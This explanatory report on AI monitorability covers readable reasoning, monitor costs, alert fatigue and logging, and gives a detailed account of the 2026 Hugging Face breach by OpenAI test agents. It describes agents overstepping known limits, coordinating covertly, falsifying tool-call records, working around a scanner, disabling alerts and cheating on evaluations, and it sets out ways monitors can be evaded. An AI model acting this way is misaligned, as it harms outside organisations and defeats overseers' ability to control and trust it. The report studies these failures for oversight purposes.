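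Redwood Research also warned against concentrating too much on accidental grading, because other parts of training may affect the reasoning more. Rewarding a model for how its final answers look can also affect its chain of thought. Training new models on the output of old ones can pass on faults in reasoning. Length limits may also affect the reasoning, since they reward models for writing less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline in monitorability, but cautioned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

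### Memory and messages that people can't read

The billing agent's notes and its message asking the testing agent to rerun the invoice tests are also readable only because current systems write them as text. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how properties such as this readability might disappear. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

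Taylor explains in a summary of the study that future systems might store memories as vectors (lists of numbers) or keep updating their weights between sessions. A reviewer can open an agent's text notes, find "always round down" and delete it. In vector memory, the same advice might be spread over thousands of numbers that also hold other information. The company could still log every number and restore an earlier version, but a reviewer would have to guess which version was sound.

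Vector messages would create a similar problem between agents. The gateway could record that the billing agent sent 4,000 numbers to the testing agent and that the tests ran soon afterwards, but not whether the billing agent had also asked the testing agent to skip one. A company that rents models through a text-only interface has some protection, because its agents can't send each other vectors. It could also have its gateway reject any message that isn't text. Neither measure would help if a vendor sold a group of agents as a single product and kept their messages on its own servers.

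The summary doesn't treat any single path as certain, but concludes from the evidence as a whole that oversight is likely to get worse without intervention. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that these pressures could compound and that some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in human language. UK AISI says that if it did, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear. The experts also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm by watching only what a system does and blocking or reversing suspicious actions. People who trust this kind of monitoring have less reason to preserve readable reasoning, while those who doubt it have no good substitute for readable reasoning. Methods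 that examine a model's internal numbers might eventually provide one. Developers are starting to use simple versions, but according to Taylor's summary, the more advanced versions are too immature for wide use in safety-critical work.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible and keep the most informative sources of evidence out of training. A chain of thought that developers have not trained to look good can then serve as an independent check on the other evidence. In his own comments, Taylor asks for more research on which kinds of training damage monitorability and which monitoring methods are likely to fail at the same time.

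### The price of a more readable model

OpenAI's 2025 study describes a trade-off that can improve monitorability. The researchers trained a series of models, varying the computing power used for initial training by a factor of about 100. They gave every model the same reinforcement learning in maths, science and programming, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared the monitorability of models that did about equally well on standard tests.

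A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The smaller model does less computation inside each token, so it has to write down more of its working. The drawback, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", is mostly the extra computing power needed each time the model runs, and sometimes also slightly worse results.

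OpenAI doesn't give a single figure for this tax, but a rough calculation shows how it arises. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight in the model. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a billing fault in 500 tokens, and a model with 20 billion weights needs 5,000. The large model uses about 10¹⁴ operations and the small one about 2 × 10¹⁴. The company would pay for twice the computing and get ten times as much reasoning to monitor. The small model would probably also take longer, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't count that extra time.

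The study has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so chance may have affected the results. The tests also covered the same kinds of problem as the training, so a small model might match a large one on competition maths but fall behind when repairing an unfamiliar billing program.

Follow-up questions are cheaper because a company can reserve them for cases that look suspicious. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, while the models could still see their original reasoning. The models' reasoning about these questions often revealed things that the original reasoning had left out, especially when the original was short. Their final answers revealed less, so a company that receives only the final answer from its vendor would lose much of the benefit.

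Competition makes all these drawbacks harder to accept. A developer that gives up looping or uses smaller models has to charge more or earn less, while its customers may not notice any difference in safety. Kahn notes that unreadable reasoning also has a commercial advantage, because it makes a model harder for competitors to copy by training on its output.

### Disclosure, accountability and required access

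The mildest proposals are for developers to consider monitorability or report on it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how each development decision affects monitorability. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five kinds of information: whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture, how legible the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much better monitoring works with the reasoning than with actions alone. They reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that no company had reported all five kinds, though each kind had been reported by at least one.

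Disclosure would let outsiders see a decline before it caused an accident. It might also reassure each developer that its competitors were making the same sacrifices. But Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting a substantial fall in monitorability, which suggests that bad publicity may not be enough to deter developers. The companies also use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

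The reported figures would be easier to check if outsiders could read the raw reasoning. Some developers have already given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, this access under agreed terms. Details of a model's architecture are more sensitive. Anthropic would generally seek to share them with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it warns that the risk of leaks is high. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

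O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal website Lawfare. They begin with the 2026 incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. They argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. The argument is strongest where responsibility depends on why something happened. If the billing agent deletes a customer's records, who is responsible might depend on whether it misunderstood a request, followed planted instructions or was trying to hide an error, and its actions may look the same in each case.

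### The case against fixing an architecture in law

A law could prohibit looped transformers or latent reasoning. Such a rule would be clear, and inspectors with access to a model's design could check compliance more easily than they could check a score on a disputed test. It would also reduce competitive pressure, because no developer under the law could gain an advantage from a prohibited design.

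But a ban on loops would allow a very deep ordinary model that does just as much computation before each token. A broader rule requiring every model to write a chain of thought would not ensure that the text included the important steps. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo base the case for monitoring on AI systems' need to think in steps to solve complex problems. As models do more of those steps internally before each token, the text could become steadily less informative even if the developer complied with the broader rule. Neither rule would prevent the damage that training can do to an ordinary transformer's chain of thought, and both could block a future design that was easier to inspect by other means.

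A forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese and/or training against CoTs?*, considers regulating the result instead of banning specific techniques. A developer could continue only if it could still monitor and audit its models, whether through their written reasoning, their internal numbers or some other method. A developer that failed because it had introduced neuralese (internal numbers that a model can reason with but people can't read) or trained against the chain of thought could undo the change and try again. One participant tentatively supported the idea because the standard would adjust as models and monitoring methods changed.

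Regulating the result seems better than banning a design, but it requires tests that haven't yet been standardized. A threshold would have to cover models with an incentive to evade monitoring, since Astra was much easier to monitor in ordinary tests than in some adversarial ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that the industry needs both political will and a common standard with careful technical specifications. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI could be one place for such a standard, since it already covers the use of models to oversee other models.

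Until there is a common threshold, each developer sets its own. OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo points out, it doesn't explain how it would define that limit. Outsiders therefore can't judge how close OpenAI has come to it with Astra, which evaded reasoning monitors better than its predecessor in some tests.

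## Who reads the logs, and what reading them costs

Even if agents go on writing in plain words, people can read only a small part of what they write. Take the 30,000 or so agents at work at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company hasn't said how much each one writes, so assume 10,000 words an hour, including reasoning, commands and results. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words an hour. To read everything as it appears, Anthropic would need

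30,000 × 10,000 / 15,000 = 20,000 people

at any moment, day and night. With 40-hour weeks, that means about 84,000 staff. The assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 1,000 words an hour would keep 2,000 people reading at once, with no time to open a file or think about what they had read. A smaller company gets no better a ratio. At 10,000 words an hour, one reader can keep up with one and a half agents, so the billing company would lose most of what it saves by using them.

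AI monitors read most logs, and people see what the monitors flag. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the practice as common. AI monitors work alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring.

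Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes how AISI uses an AI monitor and manual review to catch what cheating it can in its tests. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five sometimes cheated. When asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. In one faulty test that no model could have solved, a model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet and set off a security alert.

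### From finished sessions to running ones

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed the company's internal coding agents' sessions after each session had finished. The company could then learn that an agent had misbehaved and change its permissions, but it was too late to stop the misbehavior. Longer tasks also delay the review. If an agent does damage on the first day of a three-day task, the monitor may not review the session until the fourth day.

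OpenAI ran into this problem with a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that each step of a session can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. In one session, a security scanner blocked the model, which then worked around the scanner and openly said so in its reasoning. OpenAI paused internal use and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

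Users can review an alert with little effort because they already know the task. But they also want the task finished, so they may be too quick to decide that an alert is false.

By October, OpenAI had a larger system, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Programs called activation probes, which use little computing power, check a model's internal numbers for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer examines reasoning and tool use more closely, an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases, and people receive the alerts that may need action. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that these checks run while agents are still working.

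Coverage has grown too. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Earlier, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had no such monitors running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the July breach of Hugging Face.

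OpenAI's monitors caught a breach on 20 September. A model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It consulted a chatbot on the internet through a misconfigured network service, although its environment should have made this impossible. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

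The run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), so detection took only about a tenth of the time between the breach and the end of the run. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) explains that an automatic stop failed to occur, which confused staff. The delay seems to have done little harm, because the model never identified the person. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

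An alert may also never reach anyone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Denying the agent access to the alert settings would have prevented this, however it interpreted the instruction. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified the fixes.

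### Ten thousand alerts for ninety violations

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions, 100 of which contain a real violation. Suppose also that a good monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It would score 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, on g-mean², the measure OpenAI uses to score monitors. But it would produce 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

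The reason is that violations are rare. If p is the share of sessions with a violation, t the share of violations the monitor catches and f the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, this share depends mostly on f. A monitor that caught every violation would add only ten true alerts to the 10,100. For half the alerts to be real, a monitor that catches 90% of violations could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 11,000, instead of one in 100.

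The monitor still greatly reduces the reading. If each session lasts an hour, 30,000 agents finish a million sessions in about 33 hours. Reviewing 10,100 alerts at ten minutes each takes roughly 1,700 hours, so about 50 people would be reading at any moment instead of 20,000. But a whole 10,000-word session takes 40 minutes to read, so these reviewers would be skimming. Each would review 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift and would see a real violation about once every two or three shifts.

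Someone who has correctly dismissed a hundred alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If tired reviewers dismiss a fifth of the true alerts, the company finds 72 of the 100 violations instead of 90, even though the monitor works as well as before. Computer security has had this problem for years. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

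A second monitor can reduce the number of flagged sessions that people have to read. For example, it could read only the sessions the first monitor flagged, with the same accuracy and independent mistakes.

| | Sessions with a violation | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| The first monitor flags | 90 | 9,999 |
| The second monitor also flags | 81 | 100 |

People now receive 181 alerts, of which 45% are real. Four reviewers at a time could read all of those sessions in full. However, the company misses nine more violations. It is also unlikely to get the full benefit, because two monitors built on the same model will often flag the same harmless sessions.

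### Why nobody knows the catch rate

The 90% catch rate in this example is hard to measure in real use. The first monitor leaves about 990,000 sessions unflagged, ten of which contain a violation. If people read a random 10,000 of them, they would find 0.1 violations on average. If the monitor caught only half of the violations, they would find 0.5. In either case they would most likely find none, so months of reading might not distinguish a good monitor from a poor one.

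Developers therefore test monitors on sessions where they already know something went wrong. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system, and it also audits current internal traffic. The tests on known cases measure how often monitors catch misconduct that somebody has already seen or imagined. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect.

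AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitorability published on 2 December, is similarly cautious. It describes monitoring as a way to notice when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues an unsanctioned strategy, so that automatic safeguards or people can step in. A monitor that looks only for signs of deceit could miss harmful mistakes made without bad intent. The primer says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood". Some of the decline in monitorability that AISI has measured was also faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected.

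### Storage, computing, delay and staff

Text is cheap to store. On the same assumption of 10,000 words an hour, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would write about 2.6 trillion words a year, or about 16 terabytes at six bytes a word. At $25 per terabyte a month, storing a full year's text would cost about $400 a month. Srikumar and Nguyen say that a bank that logged every model call and reasoning step would find the cost of retaining and processing it all impractical. For plain text, most of that cost must come from the processing.

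Storage can become expensive, though, if the log saves every input in full, because the scaffold resends the whole text at every round. For an agent that makes 100 calls an hour with 50,000 words in each, such a log stores five million words an hour instead of 10,000. The year's total rises from 16 terabytes to about 8,000, and the monthly bill to about $200,000. Saving only what is new at each round avoids most of this cost. Screenshots and copies of large files also take far more space than text.

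Running the monitor costs more. A monitor that sees everything the agent saw has to process about as much text, so one as large as the agent could add a substantial part of the agent's computing cost. The best published figures come from a related system, Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for violations of its usage rules. Srikumar and Nguyen report that these once added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and reserving fuller analysis for what the check flags. To illustrate with invented figures, if a light check adds 0.5% to every session and a full review adds 25% to one session in 50, the total is 0.5% + 0.5%, or 1%. Agents' logs are longer than chat answers and harder to judge without context, so a company shouldn't count on overhead that low.

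*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on OpenAI's 2025 experiments, found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it had more computing power for each case, and that it improved more steeply when it could read the agent's chain of thought. But giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help. AISI's monitor missed more violations when it also read the full reasoning.

Delay depends on whether the agent has to wait for the monitor. If it takes 1,000 actions in a session and waits two seconds for a check on each, the session lasts 33 minutes longer. False alarms add more delay. Suppose the monitor blocks one harmless action in 1,000, independently each time. The chance that a session of 1,000 harmless actions runs without interruption is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of sessions would stop at least once and wait for a person. OpenAI made the first version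 of its July safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less often.

A company can avoid waiting for review by letting the agent act and checking afterwards, but the agent may do harm before anyone checks. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to the year's incidents by saying that detection after the event "will not be enough". A reasonable compromise is to hold for review only actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company, and to check the rest while the agent keeps working.

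Staff may be the hardest cost to reduce. To keep one responder on duty at all hours, a company needs at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. The responder also has to understand the work. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a bank's monitor flags an agent that has turned away a client, the responder must decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts.

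Independent readers add to the work. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will have access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will assess whether OpenAI would notice a model that tried to subvert its safeguards. This one assessment of one developer will take 24 person-months of skilled work. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

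### When other people want the log

A complete log also holds information its owner might not want to store. The billing agent's log contains customers' invoices, and may contain a password from a settings file or a description of an unfixed security flaw. An attacker who breaks into the log server gets all of this. The monitors need protection as well. OpenAI's investigating agent can read an agent's whole history and run code, so OpenAI runs that code in an isolated environment.

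Courts can also demand logs. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, even for users who had no connection with the lawsuit. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for no retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

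OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the court formally lifted the order on 9 October, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. So people who deleted conversations in the summer of 2025 couldn't rely on them being erased, and OpenAI couldn't have promised that they would be.

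Keeping no logs is the safest protection against theft or a court order, but it defeats the purpose of logging. Old logs can also prove useful later. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July 2026 and, according to The Straits Times, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format for agent logs to specify from the start what companies record, who can see it and how long they keep it. The billing company could also remove passwords before an entry reaches the log and record who opens each entry, because curious employees are a risk too.

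### What a small company pays

Only some of these costs shrink with the size of the company. Suppose the billing company has ten agents that each work eight hours a day in one-hour sessions. Storing their text costs almost nothing. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the 80 daily sessions produces less than one false alarm a day, so reviewers aren't exhausted by too many alerts, as they are at a large developer. The monitor's computing would add a percentage to a bill that is already small.

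The billing company still has to build a gateway and a separate log server, write down what its agents may do, and have someone ready to respond. A developer with 30,000 agents can spread that work over all of them. For the billing company, staffing a responder around the clock might cost more than the agents save. But unlike a large developer, it can limit its agents to office hours, when someone who knows the billing system is at work.

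The company can't leave the job to its vendor. OpenAI's expanded system covers only selected uses outside OpenAI, and no vendor's monitor would check that changes to tax.py had been approved unless the company supplied that rule. The relevant records may also be scattered among the vendor, the cloud provider and the toolmakers, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that these firms don't share them. A common log format would help small companies most, because they could buy a monitor that already worked with their logs.

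Until then, Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to match monitoring to risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings. They also suggest leaving some reasoning steps and tool calls out of the logs. Matching monitoring to risk seems right, but the case for logging less is weaker when text costs so little to keep. A company can keep the full text for a limited time and have a monitor read only the risky part. Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security, where companies record perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but badly for finding rare events. If a company read one in 1,000 of the million sessions in the earlier example, it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the 100 violations.

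Matching effort to risk also requires a company to guess correctly where the risk is, and OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July show that even a large developer can guess wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly argue that restrictions work only against failures that somebody has foreseen, and they want monitoring for the rest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise combines sandboxes and blocking safeguards with monitoring. A small company should probably rely more on restrictions than on monitoring. Once an administrator has set a file permission, it costs almost nothing to run and produces no alerts to read, and nobody has to watch for the actions it prevents.

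## What the records of the Hugging Face incident could and could not show

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They left a huge written record that included their reasoning, and outside investigators read much of it with the help of AI. The incident therefore gives a good idea of how useful logs are after something has gone wrong.

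OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

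Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat and found each other while doing so.

### The warnings before the breach

The message board of July was not the first. OpenAI's report and the investigators' account give this sequence.

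| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message on an improvised board |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the shared service, and take it offline |
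| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents set up new boards |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
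| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the breach to find out, and then needed Hugging Face's help. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

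Monitoring the agents' written reasoning could have raised the alarm much earlier, but OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on internal coding work and left these tests out. The alerts came instead from ordinary security tools, which detect signs such as odd network traffic or a failed service. Responders repaired the service but didn't ask why the agents were cooperating or whether they would do it again.

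The information in the records also didn't reach the right people. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or understand its significance. So OpenAI fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests with agents whose training had overlapped with the earlier board. The agents found a new way to communicate within about a day.

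Outside commentators have criticised OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames the company's incident response. A forum commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to its products, would have caught the behaviour. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

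The stored records support the critics. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training. Although such a search is much easier once people know what to look for, the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and it was already clear then that the agents were doing something OpenAI had not intended.

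In June, the test kept running while the meaning of the alert was still unclear. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit.

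On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. They contained only around 30% of the relevant agent activity, so the investigators asked for a set chosen by a simple, open search. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

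The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the main message board. This count overstates how much the agents communicated, because they split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

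Until the third visit, the investigators thought that a name appearing throughout the board referred to a phase of some joint project. The additional transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent, and usually meant one that had given others hundreds of assignments. The investigators needed the fuller set to see who had written and read which messages, and so how organised the work had been.

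### What the reasoning revealed about motive

The agents' actions alone suggested that they were looking for answers to the test. They searched Hugging Face's private datasets, where solutions might be stored, and OpenAI's report describes them as trying to find or steal solutions.

The agents' reasoning suggests that many of them attacked another company mainly to learn how their grader worked. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They held back because they believed that a grading program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers. Someone with only the record of actions would struggle to explain why agents broke in to look for answers they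 could already produce.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. In its classification, the main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

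The agents' written reasoning also showed that they knew their conduct was unwanted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. The agents therefore probably did not misunderstand their instructions, and a developer would need a different remedy for agents that understand a limit and cross it. It is less certain how common this awareness was, because the check for it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

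A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But such concerns rarely limited what agents did, and no agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and some saw no easy way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

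All this depends on the reasoning being honest. The investigators found no sign that agents had disguised their chain of thought. Many agents wanted to mislead the grader about their actions, but the agents seemed to have little interest in deceiving human readers. Investigators can't assume later models will be as open, since Astra wrote much less in some of OpenAI's tests when it knew a monitor would read its reasoning.

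### Falsified entries and missing time

Agents falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of a tool call didn't match what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small experiments that were easy to spot. They also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out because it would be hard to detect.

Their first search for deception had missed even these obvious cases, which they found only on the third visit. A hash chain would not have exposed the cases either, but a second record of what ran, made somewhere the agents couldn't reach, might have.

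OpenAI's report says that the attempts it observed to manipulate these records did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators say that the transcripts they received contained entries that agents had altered. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to resolve the difference.

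Agents that tried to rewrite existing entries seem to have failed. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism produced. Keeping the log away from the agents apparently worked in this case.

The records also had ordinary gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and agents sent some messages by other routes. The records also don't show why the attack ended as it did, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know which, so they can't say what the agents would have done with more time.

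The volume of text caused the most pervasive uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or about 31 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

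Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they were. Sol also made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. They saw no case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. AISI has a similar concern about monitors that share a model family with the system they check.

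### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set most of the terms of the investigation. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had added. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the review as limited to 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore did not cover the first message boards in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope.

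The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public. They were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it, and they reported that it had not. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had over 100, so many of these passages appear only in paraphrase in the public version. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

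These terms limited the investigation's independence, because the company under investigation helped decide what outsiders would ask and what the public would read. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a subtler pressure in a footnote. They knew that their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

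OpenAI presented the work as a third-party assessment that would inform its own report. When the investigators asked for broader data in early August, OpenAI replied that assembling everything would take substantial extra time, but later supplied most of what they wanted. The investigators praise OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

Wijk and colleagues want developers to bring in independent researchers early when such incidents occur. They had already published a description of what such an investigation could cover, and three of its topics are missing from this one: whether the misconduct belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI discusses the role of training in its own report, but the investigators didn't check its account. As long as access is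 voluntary, investigators have to consider whether they will be invited back after a harsh report. A legal right of access after serious incidents would reduce that pressure.

### Why the October replay is weak evidence

In its August report, OpenAI claimed that its newer monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it published the results of running those monitors on the recorded activity. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolation and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

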